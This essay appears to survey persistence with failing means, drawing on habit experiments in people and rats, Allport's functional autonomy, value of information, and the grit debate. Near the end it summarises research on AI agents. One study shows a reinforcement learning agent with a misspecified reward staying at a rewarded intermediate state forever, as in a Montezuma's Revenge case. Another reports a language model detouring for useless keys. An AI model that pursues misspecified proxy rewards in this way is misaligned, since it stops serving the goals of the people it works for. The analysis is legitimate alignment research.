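On average, the compulsive players took in less of what the researchers told them. Even after passing the quiz, they blamed the safe planet for attacks more than the other players did. But Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues found that many compulsive players corrected their beliefs and came to like the harmful planet less without changing their behavior.

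Zeng and colleagues asked whether such players were clicking out of habit. After each round, players estimated how they had divided their clicks and said which division would have earned the most points. If they had been clicking out of habit, we might expect them to misjudge their own division or to name a different one as the best. But in all three groups, both answers closely matched the players' actual clicks, so the compulsive players apparently thought they were playing well.

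Zeng and colleagues conclude that these players fail to turn what they know about the planets into a plan. In the vending machine example, such a person would agree that one machine causes the aches but still think that using both is the best policy.

There are two reasons for caution. First, players gave their answers on sliders that started at the midpoint, so someone who clicked on both planets equally and left the sliders alone would have looked perfectly consistent, although the researchers excluded people who failed their attention checks. Second, a player can consistently believe that a planet causes all the attacks and that it is still worth clicking on. In the version with a 20% chance of losing 20%, a click on the harmful planet gained 50 points and lost 4% of the player's total, on average. If we ignore the shield and the rule that only one ship could appear at a time, clicking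 lost points on average only for players with more than 1,250 points. The researchers told players which planet brought the pirates, but not whether the rewards made up for the attacks. Some of the compulsive players may have combined their beliefs and values properly but got the arithmetic wrong.

Whatever the cause, the differences between people seem to last. Zeng and colleagues tested 128 of the players again six months later, with the harmful planet chosen again, and most fell into the same group as before. A player's group in the first test predicted their group in the second better than questionnaires about mental flexibility, habits and drinking did, though far from perfectly.

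### Pressing a key that makes no difference

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often perform rituals they know are pointless. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, 27 patients and 27 healthy people could press a key once a second for a chance of winning 25 pence. In some two-minute rounds, they could also win money during seconds when they did not press. After each round, they rated the effect of pressing from −100 (it always prevented the reward) to 100 (it always caused it). The table gives the results of five rounds.

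| Chance of money with and without a press | Contingency | Seconds with a press: healthy people | Seconds with a press: patients | Rating: healthy people | Rating: patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0 | 0.6 | 62% | 56% | 56 | 54 |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 38% | 53% | 22 | 33 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 29% | 38% | 10 | 8 |
| 0.3 and 0.6 | −0.3 | 29% | 32% | −13 | −9 |
| 0 and 0.6 | −0.6 | 20% | 21% | −55 | −33 |

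The groups' ratings did not differ reliably. But when some of the money came free, as in the second row, the healthy people pressed much less while the patients hardly changed. Twelve patients pressed at least as much in the second row as in the first, compared with two healthy people. The researchers concluded that the patients knew what pressing did but used this knowledge less, probably because they were pressing out of habit.

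However, pressing cost no money in this experiment. In the second row, each press raised the chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.6, so anyone who wanted as much money as possible should have pressed every second. The patients did slightly better, winning in about 46% of seconds (0.53 × 0.6 + 0.47 × 0.3), compared with about 41% for the healthy people.

When the contingency was zero, pressing was useless but harmless. Across these rounds, the patients pressed slightly more than the healthy people, but the difference could have been due to chance. When pressing lost them money, the patients held back as much as the healthy people did. The experiment therefore suggests that patients' actions are less closely tied to their knowledge, but it does not suggest that they persist with an action that harms them.

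All 27 healthy people, and all 22 patients whose answers are available, also said they had noticed that pressing made no difference in some rounds. Ten of these patients said they had kept pressing in those rounds anyway, compared with one healthy person. Only two patients said they pressed out of habit or couldn't stop. Three wanted to check whether anything had changed, and three pressed in case the money stopped if they didn't. These six may have been acting on a goal, since checking is sensible when nothing is lost by it.

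*Relating goal-directed behaviour to grazing in persons with obesity* reports a similar gap between knowledge and action. Participants with obesity and features of an eating disorder knew which actions produced which outcomes, but were slower than others to switch to the more rewarding action. But they did adjust when an outcome became less appealing. A habit should persist through both kinds of change, so habit alone doesn't easily explain the difference.

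### How practice might turn an action into a habit

A habit is a response that a situation triggers because of past repetition, regardless of the outcome's current value. In the 1980s, Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues found that rats with moderate training stopped pressing a lever for food they had come to dislike, while rats with long training kept pressing. Dickinson proposed in 1985 that an action stays goal-directed as long as the animal experiences a correlation between how fast it acts and how much reward it gets. On his account, when that correlation weakens, the animal's knowledge that the action produces the reward also weakens, and habit takes over. Bouton describes this as still the dominant idea.

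The correlation depends partly on the schedule of rewards. On a ratio schedule, each press has the same chance of producing a pellet. If one press in 15 produces a pellet, a rat that presses 30 times a minute gets two pellets a minute, and one that presses 60 times gets four. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after a certain time and the next press collects it. If the wait is random and averages 30 seconds, a rat that presses 30 times a minute gets about 1.93 pellets a minute, and one that presses 60 times gets about 1.97. Pressing twice as fast adds almost nothing, although a rat that never pressed would get no food. Rats form habits faster on interval schedules, as Dickinson's account predicts.

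Long practice has a similar effect. A rat that is new to the task varies how fast it presses, and gets more food when it presses faster. An experienced rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer sees what happens when it presses less.

Bouton points out that few experimenters have directly tested whether this is why practice produces habits, and his own results are a problem for the account. In his experiments with tones, the rats earned pellets only while the tone was on and hardly pressed at other times, so pressing and rewards were strongly correlated. Under this account, that correlation should have prevented a habit, but the rats formed one when every tone brought a pellet. Bouton suggests that they stopped attending to an action once its reward had become predictable.

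### Why it is hard to create a habit in the laboratory

Experimenters have had much less success producing habits in people by having them practise. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys for two snacks, some for one day and others for three. The participants then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough. Those who had trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for that snack.

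de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts to find such an effect, including two repetitions of Tricomi's experiment. All five failed. In one of them, 74 students learned to press a left or right pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist on that side. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, and told the students that this wrist was now safe. A student with a habit should have kept pressing that pedal, but the longer practice did not make this more likely.

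These experiments all changed the value of the outcome. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, changed the contingency instead. Over three days, participants learned to press a key when they saw a certain shape, and each press had a 0.6 chance of earning coins. They practised four times as much with one shape as with another. Then the rule changed. Pressing still had a 0.6 chance of earning coins, but not pressing now had a 0.9 chance. In the first of three experiments, 50 students had been pressing in 90% of seconds for the well-practised shape and in 88% for the other. After the change, they pressed in 38% and 36%. The extra practice made no difference in this experiment, and the other two gave no evidence that it did.

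Participants still pressed fairly often when they should have waited, in more than 60% of seconds in the second experiment. This was not necessarily habit, because someone who pressed every second would have kept winning 60% of the time, as before, and would never have discovered that waiting now worked better. Participants' ratings of the effect of pressing varied widely after the change, which suggests that some of them had not noticed the change.

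Goal-directed actions can also look like habits to experimenters. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that this will happen if a procedure barely reduces the value of an outcome. A person who has eaten a lot of crisps but would still enjoy a few more has a good reason to keep pressing a button to get them.

People may still have habits that these experiments failed to produce, because a few days of pressing keys may be too little practice. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* proposes studying habits that people already have. For example, people have spent years learning that red means stop and green means go, so researchers can ask them to do the reverse and count their mistakes. But these mistakes don't show that practice turned a goal-directed action into a habit, because the experimenters did not control the practice.

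The failures also affect how we should explain persistence in patients. de Wit and colleagues think that compulsive people who fail these tests may have weak control by goals rather than strong habits. Molinero and colleagues point out that the experiment on obsessive-compulsive disorder did not vary the amount of practice, so it could not show that a habit had formed.

### How a habit can become goal-directed again

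Bouton and his colleagues found that rats still know what an action produces after it has become a habit. Some theorists have assumed that the habit replaces this knowledge. The researchers trained rats until pressing a lever for food pellets had become a habit, so that the rats kept pressing after they had learned to dislike the pellets. Some of the rats then received a different food in their home cages for 30 minutes just before the test. Among these rats, those that disliked the pellets pressed less than those that didn't. They had all eaten beforehand, so fullness can't explain the difference. In another experiment, a single session in which the lever unexpectedly produced a different food had a similar effect.

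Moving rats to a different place also made their pressing depend again on whether they liked the pellets. The rats had learned to press in one chamber and then practised in a second until they formed a habit there. The change occurred both when they returned to the first chamber and when they entered a third, where they had never pressed. Bouton concludes that the habit suppresses the original knowledge mainly where the habit was formed, much as extinction suppresses a response mainly where the reward stopped coming. He describes a similar experience of his own, in which he found himself driving to his laboratory, realised that it was Sunday and he wanted groceries, and changed course.

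Bouton suggests that the experimenters who tried to create habits in people and found none may have created them and then accidentally reversed them, for instance by surprising the participants. This is possible, but until someone identifies the feature of the experiments that reversed the habits, these results count against the idea that practice easily creates habits in people.

A surprise or a new place makes a habitual action depend on the agent's beliefs again, but it doesn't correct those beliefs. If the thirsty person pays out of habit at a broken machine, a surprise may make them stop and think, but they will still pay if they haven't realised the machine is broken.

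### Telling the causes apart

The table applies these distinctions to the person with the two machines.

| Where the path breaks | What the person might say | What information would change | Test that identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never learned which machine causes the aches | "I keep getting stomach aches and I don't know why." | Their belief, and then their choice of machine | Ask them what causes the aches, then tell them and see whether they switch |
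| They know the cause, but it doesn't change their plan | "That machine gives me aches, but using both is still best." | Their belief about the cause, but not their choice; working out the total cost with them might change it | Ask them which choice is best; their answer matches what they do |
| They know which choice is best, but don't make it | "I know I should use the other one, but I keep using this one." | Little, since they already know the facts | Ask them which choice is best; their answer differs from what they do, even when the mistake costs them something |
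| They choose the machine out of habit | "I wasn't thinking about it." | Their belief, but not their choice until something makes them pay attention | Make the soda unappealing and withhold it during the test; they keep paying in the usual place but not in a new one |

Someone can have more than one of these problems. A person who has used both machines every day for years may have formed a habit without learning where the aches come from, and would then need both the facts and something to interrupt the routine. Experimenters can't ask a rat which lever causes the shocks or which one it would be best to press, so they find it much harder to tell a rat that doesn't know from one that knows and presses anyway.

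## Can a means come to be wanted for its own sake?

Someone may also persist with a failing means because they no longer want it only as a means. In *Irrational Desires*, Hubin (1991) imagines a woman who has so often enjoyed a cool drink after turning on a tap that she now wants to turn on taps for its own sake, whether or not she wants water.

Hubin argues that whether a desire is instrumental depends on how it relates now to the person's other beliefs and desires, not on its origin. Something once wanted for its own sake can also come to be wanted only as a means. Someone who ran for fun as a child may now run only to stay fit.

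For most people a dry tap is a failure, but it still gives this woman something she wants. We can show the difference by adding a term to the formula for the pull of a means:

**pull of the action = [P(end given action) − P(end without action)] × value of the end + value of the action itself − cost**

Suppose an agent values a glass of water at 10, can get it only from one tap, and values the effort of turning the tap at −1. If she doesn't value turning the tap for its own sake, the net value of turning it is 9 while the water runs and −1 once the supply fails, so she stops. If she also values turning it at 2 for its own sake, the net value falls from 11 to 1, and she carries on. Further proof that the tap is dry won't stop her, because that extra value doesn't depend on getting water.

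### Motives that outlast their first purpose

The psychologist Gordon Allport thought changes like this were common. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but then sustain themselves, as a tree goes on living without the seed it came from. A man may first go to sea to earn a living and still long for the sea after he has become a wealthy banker. A good workman can't bring himself to do a careless job, even when careful work costs him money. Many other theories in the 1930s traced every adult motive to a few instincts or bodily needs.

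Allport also cited experiments in which rats that had learned a habit while hungry often performed it when they were full. In another experiment, Willard Olson put an irritating substance on rats' ears twice, four days apart. A month after the experiment began, he could find no trace of irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still cleaning their ears much more than other rats.

These experiments show that behaviour can outlast whatever started it, but not that the rats wanted ear-cleaning for its own sake, because a habit would look the same. The human examples are closer to the evidence Allport needed, but they are anecdotes, and the banker might want other things from the sea, such as company or a rest from work.

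This is the usual objection to functional autonomy. The first reward has gone, but perhaps a less obvious one still maintains the behaviour. Allport discussed two related objections:

- Behaviourists said that unnoticed signals could revive an old motive. An angler who has always fished in fine June weather may feel like fishing whenever the thermometer in his city home reaches the right temperature. Allport replied that chance signals can't explain why people seek out what interests them and overcome obstacles to get it.
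- William McDougall, who traced motives to instincts, asked why practice doesn't turn every skill into a motive. Adults have practised walking and dressing for decades, but they usually walk to get somewhere and dress for some further reason.

Allport accepted that McDougall had a point and revised the theory. He now held that a skill supplies its own motive only while a person is still perfecting it. A learner may be eager to drive for its own sake, whereas an experienced driver mostly drives to get somewhere. Art and science can hold someone's interest for life because nobody finishes perfecting them.

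The revision makes Hubin's example look unusual, since almost everyone has mastered the use of taps. It also lets a critic propose mastery as the hidden reward. If people lose interest in a skill once they have perfected it, they may have wanted mastery all along and practised as a means to it. Allport could answer that mastering sailing is at least a new end, quite different from earning a living. That seems right, but then the new end is mastering sailing, and sailing itself may still be only a means.

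### How long does a signal keep its acquired value?

A signal that regularly accompanies a reward can become rewarding too, and psychologists call such a signal a conditioned reinforcer. If animals kept working for the signal indefinitely after the reward stopped, that would be some evidence that a thing can keep the value it first got from something else.

*Oxytocin Differentially Affects Sucrose Taking and Seeking in Male and Female Rats* describes a common way to study this question. Rats pressed a lever for sucrose pellets, and each pellet came with five seconds of light and sound. Then, in daily two-hour sessions for at least a week, pressing produced no pellets, light or sound. Once a rat had pressed no more than 20 times a day for two days in a row, its presses again produced the light and sound, but still no sucrose.

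In a similar test in *A Novel Assay Allowing Drug Self-Administration, Extinction, and Reinstatement Testing*, eight mice that had gone without sucrose for at least ten days pressed more when the signal for sucrose returned than in the session before. Heroin, a saline injection and the smell of a predator had no clear effect, so the increase was probably not just a reaction to something new.

The signal had therefore kept some of its power for at least ten days. But experimenters usually withhold the signal as well as the reward during extinction. In *Lack of Increased Immediate Early Gene Expression in Rats Reinstating Cocaine-Seeking Behavior*, for example, rats spent 14 daily 4.5-hour sessions without cocaine or the light and tone that had accompanied it. An animal treated this way has had no chance to learn that the signal now comes without the reward.

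Suppose a light has acquired a value of 5, and the animal updates that value by the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2. If the light comes on ten times with no reward, its value falls to 5 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.5. But the value stays at 5 for as long as the light stays off. So an effect after ten days may only mean that the animal has had no chance to revise the value.

The animals may also have pressed because the signal made them expect sucrose again. A better experiment would first make the sucrose unappealing, then let the animals learn a new action that produced only the signal, and continue for many sessions. If they kept working for the signal throughout, their behavior would be hard to explain by an expected reward or an old habit of pressing. These three studies were designed for other purposes, so they provide little evidence about how long the signal keeps its acquired value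 when it repeatedly comes without sucrose.

Allport granted that a conditioned reflex soon dies out unless the original reward or stimulus sometimes returns. He thought people were often different, and gave the example of a single accident that causes a lifelong phobia. But someone who never drives again after a crash is like a rat that never sees the light, because they don't have the uneventful journeys that might reduce their fear.

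### A test for the two kinds of desire

To test whether a person wants something only as a means, we can break its link to the end, make sure they know this, offer them a better means, and see whether the motivation remains. For Hubin's woman, we would turn off the water at the mains, show her the closed valve, and put a jug of cold water next to the tap.

All of these steps are necessary. If we only turned off the water, she might try the tap because she didn't know it was off. If we told her but gave her no other water, she might try it in the hope that we were wrong, since even a small chance of a drink is worth a little effort when she is thirsty. With the jug beside her, she no longer has any reason to turn the tap as a way of getting water.

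The tap also has to be easy to reach. When turning it was worth 2 to her and the effort took away 1, she carried on. If she also had to climb some stairs, and that took away another 3, the pull would be −2 and she would stay where she was, although she would still want to turn the tap. Similarly, a person who slightly enjoys putting coins into a broken vending machine would not do so at the usual price, so their behaviour would not show the enjoyment.

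If she keeps turning the tap, she may want to do it for its own sake, but there are other explanations to rule out.

| Why she might carry on | What to try next | Result that supports this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Ask her what she is doing, or take her to an unfamiliar kitchen | She stops when she pays attention or is somewhere new |
| She wants something else from it, such as the feel of cold metal | Give her that in another way | She loses interest in the tap |
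| Some part of her mind still links taps with water | Compare days when she is thirsty with days when she isn't | She turns the tap more when thirsty |
| She wants to turn taps for its own sake | Do all of the above | She still wants to, and will go to some trouble to do it |

### What the test can't settle

*Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* (Noggle 1995) gives the third explanation in the table. Noggle once cut himself while opening a box. The following week he reached for a knife to open another box and felt a sudden urge not to touch it, so strong that he drew back his hand. He still believed that the knife was safe enough to use, but he suggests that he also had a "quasi-belief" that it would cut him. A quasi-belief combines with desires as a belief does, but the person can't find it by introspection, may reject what it represents, and can't remove it simply by learning the facts.

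On this account, a conditioned desire that survives our test may still be instrumental. Noggle imagines an office worker called Hansel, whose colleague gives him a cookie whenever he works hard. After three months the cookies stop, but Hansel goes on working hard. If he was starving when he got the cookies, he may have acquired a quasi-belief that work relieves hunger. If he was well fed and the cookies made him feel appreciated, the quasi-belief may be that work raises his self-esteem. Noggle predicts that hunger will increase Hansel's motivation to work in the first case and make no difference in the second.

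We could apply the same check to the woman and her taps. It would be good evidence, but not proof, because thirst might make her want to turn taps, but not as a means to getting water, just as pain gave Chappell an aversion to ice cream itself. We also can't rule out every other end she might have, because a critic can always suggest another.

If she stops, that doesn't prove that she only ever wanted water. Hubin shows why in his criticism of the philosopher Richard Brandt, who held that a desire is irrational if it wouldn't survive repeated, vivid awareness of the relevant facts. Hubin points out that a person who wants tripe for dinner might lose the desire after thinking hard about where tripe comes from. This could be mere squeamishness, and it doesn't show that anything was wrong with wanting tripe. Similarly, showing the woman a filthy pipe to convince her that the tap is dry may put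 her off taps altogether. To check, we could show a second woman like her an equally filthy pipe that still carried water. If she lost interest too, the dirt was probably the cause.

Some of the disagreement is about what to call the result. Hubin asks whether a desire depends on the person's other beliefs and desires, and it isn't obvious whether a quasi-belief should count as a belief here. The answer affects whether the woman has a reason to turn the tap. Hubin thinks that if someone simply wants to hold a saucer of mud, she has a reason to do so, however strange we find it. Noggle thinks that satisfying a desire based on a false quasi-belief does a person no good, apart from relieving any frustration. On his view, if the woman is drawn to dry taps by a quasi-belief that they give water, getting rid of the urge would be as good for her as satisfying it.

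### What happens when an agent gets rewards for the means

We can sometimes see what an artificial agent treats as an end, because engineers write it down or train it in. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. In Yudkowsky's idealised decision-maker, a means gets its value only from what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows what can happen if a little of the value of a means gets into the reward function by mistake.

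Their example has three states. The agent starts in a common state, which gives a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching the means, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the end, which gives a large reward M. From the end it goes straight back to the common state.

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. If the agent always tries to move on, a full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. It earns 100 − 1 = 99 per round, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best it can do. The worst it can do is −1 per step, by staying at the means forever.

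Now we need the value of each state, meaning the future reward the agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible, measured here relative to the common state. The end has a value of about 99. The means has a value of about 97, although its own reward is −1, because the end is only one step away. Marklund and colleagues suppose that the agent learns from a mixture of the true reward and this value:

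**mistaken reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value**

β is the share of value in the mixture. The agent compares what it would get by staying at the means with what it would get by going round.

| β | Mistaken reward per step for staying at the means | Mistaken reward per step for going round | What the agent does | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.97 | Goes round | 0.97 |
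| 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.98 | Goes round | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 3.90 | 1.02 | Stays at the means | −1 |

With these numbers, the mistake does no harm until β reaches about 0.02, and above that the agent gets the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any β above zero, the agent will stay at the means if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Their proof takes ε below β/3 and M above 9/β², which is 3,600 for a β of 0.05, but the table shows that the agent can fail well outside these bounds.

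The example depends on two conditions. First, the end is very rewarding but the agent can't reach it often. If the agent could always leave the common state at once, a round would take three steps and, with β at 0.05, earn about 33 per step, compared with 0.7 for staying. Second, the agent can easily stay at the means, which has a high value but a poor reward of its own. An agent that had to move on after one step couldn't get stuck there.

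Mixtures like this can arise when a system learns a reward function from people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, an assistant may conclude that she likes vegetables, and cook more of them when it should be looking for healthier ice cream. Marklund and colleagues prove that one common method, given enough data, can learn the value of each state in place of the reward. This happens when people choose between single steps according to where each one leads, but the method assumes that they are choosing the immediate reward. The result is the worst case, β = 1. With ε = 0.01, the agent will then stay at the means as long as M is above about 1.01.

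They also describe an agent that learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a reward function of this kind. The player has to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level. The learned function gave some reward for reaching the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. This fits both conditions, since play ends when the level is finished, whereas the agent could keep collecting rewards on the ladder. But the theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of a mixture to be too strict for most real systems.

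In one sense, this agent does pursue a means for its own sake. It would stay at the means even if we removed the path to the end, told it the path was gone, or offered a faster route that still yielded no more reward. It would also learn nothing from never reaching the end, because it gets the reward it expects at every step and so has no prediction errors to correct. But the agent had the means as an end from the start, whereas the woman with the taps began with an instrumental desire that later became intrinsic. The means was instrumental for the people whose goals the reward function was supposed to capture.

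### A language model and a useless key

When we don't know the reward function, we have to judge from behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, a means that was no longer useful. The tests used mazes drawn with text symbols. The model saw the whole maze, chose one step at a time, and was told to reach a goal in as few steps as possible.

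In the first version, the model had to fetch a key to get past a locked door, and it succeeded in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs.

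The key seems to have attracted the model, but less than these figures might suggest. Without the door, about 97% of the model's moves were still the best available, and mistaken moves towards the key made up only about 2% of the total. Some of those would have happened by chance, since a random step in an open maze brings the player closer to any given square about half the time. With two equally short routes, one of them passing the key, a model that ignored the key would still be expected to pick it up in roughly half of its successful runs.

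The experiment also left out part of the test for an intrinsic desire, because the researchers removed the link between the key and the goal without making this plain to the model. The instructions still said that keys open doors and that the player must pick up the key before opening one. The model could see that there was no door, but its reasoning effort was set low, and it may have applied the rule without checking. Another explanation, which Arghal and colleagues suggest, is that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games and didn't always suppress this association. That would be closer to a habit or a quasi-belief than to wanting keys for their own sake.

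A stricter version would tell the model that the key does nothing, remove the rule about doors from the instructions, and place the key at different distances from the shortest route. Some mazes would have an equally noticeable object in place of the key, to check whether the model is drawn to anything that stands out. If the model went several steps out of its way for keys but not for the other objects, the instructions could no longer explain the detours, though a learned association still could.

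## When is it reasonable to keep trying after repeated failure?

So far the thirsty person has paid only when the next soda seemed worth the coins. But each payment also gives them evidence about the machine that they can use on later visits, so it can be worth spending a coin they will probably lose.

Suppose a machine is either sound, and delivers nine times in ten, or dead. The person began 99.7% sure that it was sound, but three lost coins have lowered the probability to about 0.25. Taken alone, one more try is worth:

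**0.25 × 0.9 × 10 − 3 = −0.75**

Now suppose that the person works in the building and would like to buy 20 more sodas later. If the machine is sound, each of those purchases is worth 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6. A dead machine never delivers, so a soda on the next try would prove that this one works. The chance of that is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and the try is worth at least:

**−0.75 + 0.225 × 20 × 6 = 26.25**

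It is worth slightly more than this because the person can keep playing after a fourth loss. The chance that the machine is sound would then be about 3%, and a fifth coin would still be worth 0.77 on average. After a fifth loss, another coin would be worth −2.61, so they should stop.

Learning whether the first machine works is much less valuable when there is a good alternative. Suppose a second machine stands next to the first, and each purchase from it is worth 5. Finding out that the first machine works would then add only 1 to the value of each later purchase. If the first machine takes the coins, the person can still buy today's soda from the second, but they have lost 3. The table compares trying the first machine once more with giving up on it.

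| Later purchases | Value of one more try, with no other machine | Value of one more try, with a second machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 | −1.88 |
| 1 | 0.60 | −1.65 |
| 5 | 6.00 | −0.75 |
| 20 | 26.25 | 2.63 |

With no other machine, a single later purchase is enough to justify the try. With the second machine, it takes nine.

These numbers apply only if the machine's condition lasts. If it worked or failed at random from day to day, getting a soda today would be little evidence that it would work tomorrow. The person must also be willing to act on what they learn, because someone who would keep paying whatever happened gains nothing from the information.

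### When early bad luck goes uncorrected

A person who gives up after a few early losses stops collecting evidence, so they may never discover that the losses were bad luck. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. They offered it as another explanation for why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change, which others had attributed to their character.

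Suppose 100 people try a new machine that works half the time, so paying has a true pull of 2. They don't know how reliable it is, so each starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior and updates it after every try. About 25 of them lose their first two coins. Their estimate falls to 1/4, paying seems to have a pull of −0.5, and they leave. About 25 others get two sodas, and their estimate rises to 3/4. They keep paying, and later losses bring their estimate back towards 1/2. The people who left get no more evidence, so their estimate stays too low.

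Denrell shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the effect remains even if people keep choosing an option, but less often once it seems worse. He also shows that most Bayesian learners in this position underestimate the option. The 25 people who left therefore need not have reasoned badly about the machine, since an estimate of 1/4 is correct given what they had seen.

They may still have been wrong to leave. A third coin would have had a 1/4 chance of producing a soda, and a soda would have raised their estimate to 2/5 and the pull of later purchases to 1. The coin was therefore worth spending if they expected to want at least three more sodas. They could also have learned more by watching other customers. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) describes how people who wrongly avoid something never get the information that would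 correct them, but this is only true if they can't get it another way.

### Do people give up too early or too late?

Sukhov, Dubey and colleagues, in *When to Keep Trying and When to Let Go*, designed a game to compare when people quit with when they should. According to Science News Explores' *Sometimes the best way to reach a goal may be to quit*, more than 3,500 players each had 100 chances to press a coloured button that sometimes gave a point. They could ask for a new colour at any time but couldn't go back to an old one, and nobody told them how often each colour gave a point. Most players tried only a few colours and stayed with a colour much longer than they should have. Purohit and Srivastava (2026) also describe people as persisting past the best time to quit.

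In a 2004 experiment by Brian Zikmund-Fisher, most people stopped too soon. They paid a small fee for each ball they drew from an urn of 100, and the game ended when they found a winning ball. The urn had an 85% chance of holding 25 winning balls and a 15% chance of holding none. The best plan was to quit at the tenth draw, but three quarters of the participants had quit by the sixth. After six misses, the chance that the urn held winning balls was still about 49%.

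*Over and Under Commitment to a Course of Action* (2021) offers a possible explanation. It reports that people are more likely to rethink a plan to continue after recent losses, and a plan to stop after recent gains. In the urn game, every draw before the end is a loss. A poor button still gives a point now and then, which may keep the player from wondering whether another colour would be better.

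### Should a committed person ask for more evidence?

It is harder to say when someone should give up on a novel or a doctorate, because they can't repeat the same attempt many times and count the results. *Grit* (Morton and Paul, 2019) argues that people often abandon such goals because setbacks make them doubt that further effort will succeed, not because they are too weak to bear the setbacks. The doubt is often reasonable. Most successful novelists were rejected many times first, but so were many more people who never succeeded.

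Most difficult projects look hopeless at some point, so someone who always switched when another good option looked more promising would find it hard to finish one. Morton and Paul therefore think that a person who commits to a goal should raise their evidential threshold, which is how strong new evidence must be before they change their mind about their chances of success.

Their argument depends on the claim that the same evidence can sometimes reasonably lead people to different conclusions. If so, more than one habit of handling evidence is reasonable. Concern for the truth rules out the unreasonable habits, and a person may then prefer whichever of the rest best serves their goals. Someone with a hard goal is best served by a habit that keeps them from despairing too early. For example, a student who is still choosing between subjects may rule out English after one terrible essay, but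 once she has committed to physics, she shouldn't conclude from one terrible exam that she can't do it.

Suppose a novelist's book has an even chance of eventually finding a publisher, and each rejection multiplies the odds by 0.9. Once the chance falls below 0.3, which takes 9 rejections, a friend concludes that the book will fail. The novelist doesn't conclude this until the chance falls below 0.1, which takes 21.

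The example also suggests an objection. After nine rejections, both people should put the chance at 0.28. Whether the novelist should go on seems to depend on that number and on what else she could do with her time, not on when she considers the question settled. Morton and Paul prefer to treat people as deciding from beliefs, not exact probabilities. They expect the outline of their view to work for probabilities too, but don't fill in the details. They are right that few people could give a precise probability for their own career. But when someone can, as at the vending machine, it isn't clear what a higher threshold adds.

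### Is grit just wishful thinking?

Morton and Paul think the usefulness of a belief can affect only how much evidence a person asks for, and is not itself evidence for the belief. They set limits on this effect, so a wishful thinker can't keep asking for more evidence forever.

Committing to a world-class running career doesn't make it reasonable to expect one if you are an adult who has often tried to run a mile in under ten minutes and never managed it. The higher threshold applies only to new evidence, and the old evidence was already strong enough. A committed person must also pay attention to setbacks. They should change how they train or write, keep track of the failures, and lower their expectations sharply if the failures mount up. The threshold applies equally to good and bad news, whereas someone who learns more from success than from failure has a different learning rate for each.

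In *Plan B* (2022), summarised on PhilArchive, Paul adds that when the evidence is unfavourable, we should be at most agnostic about whether we will succeed.

Marušić (2022), in *No Grit without Freedom*, thinks that commitment is the wrong way to explain when it is reasonable to keep trying. He compares a graduate student who keeps sending papers to a leading journal with a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine for the jackpot. Even if both are committed and have similar odds, the student seems much more reasonable. Marušić thinks this is because her efforts affect whether she succeeds, while the gambler has no influence once the coin is in the slot.

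Morton and Paul could reply that the odds of a slot machine are easy to find out, so reasonable people can't disagree about them. That reply works for a gambler who knows the odds. But a gambler who doesn't know them might have inconclusive evidence, and his commitment still wouldn't seem to justify much optimism. Marušić is right that it matters whether effort can help.

He also objects that if the higher threshold applies only to new evidence, people who looked into a project less carefully beforehand have more room for grit afterwards. And if a bookmaker asks the student why she will succeed where others failed, she can't cite her commitment, because it isn't evidence that she will succeed. Marušić thinks she should instead treat her setbacks as difficulties to deal with, to the extent that the outcome is up to her. But Morton and Paul point out that people who start something difficult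 often don't know whether their efforts will be enough, so a setback can be both a difficulty to overcome and evidence that they can't overcome it.

The person at the vending machine is more like the gambler, because they can't get better at making a dead machine work. Grit therefore gives them no reason to pay again, although the value of information might.

### When another failure would be very costly

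Morton and Paul think people who live in poverty or face severe discrimination may do better to keep a low threshold for giving up. A student with little money who persists with a course and fails it may lose their funding and have to leave college, while a richer student could take another course. Giving up early may then be good reasoning rather than a lack of character.

In *Is Grit Irrational for Akratic Agents?*, Radoilska (2023) disagrees, at least about people who repeatedly act against their own better judgement. One of her fictional cases is a retired executive who stops drinking, relapses after his farewell party and starts treatment again. His record is evidence that he will fail again. Radoilska argues that someone like him needs more resilience, because telling him to give more weight to such evidence would make his condition worse.

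Both arguments can be right about their own examples. The student can drop one course and still get a degree another way, but the executive has no good alternative to giving up alcohol. Whether it is reasonable to keep trying depends on how bad another failure would be compared with stopping, and lack of money or a history of failure can affect either one.

### Why not reconsider after every setback?

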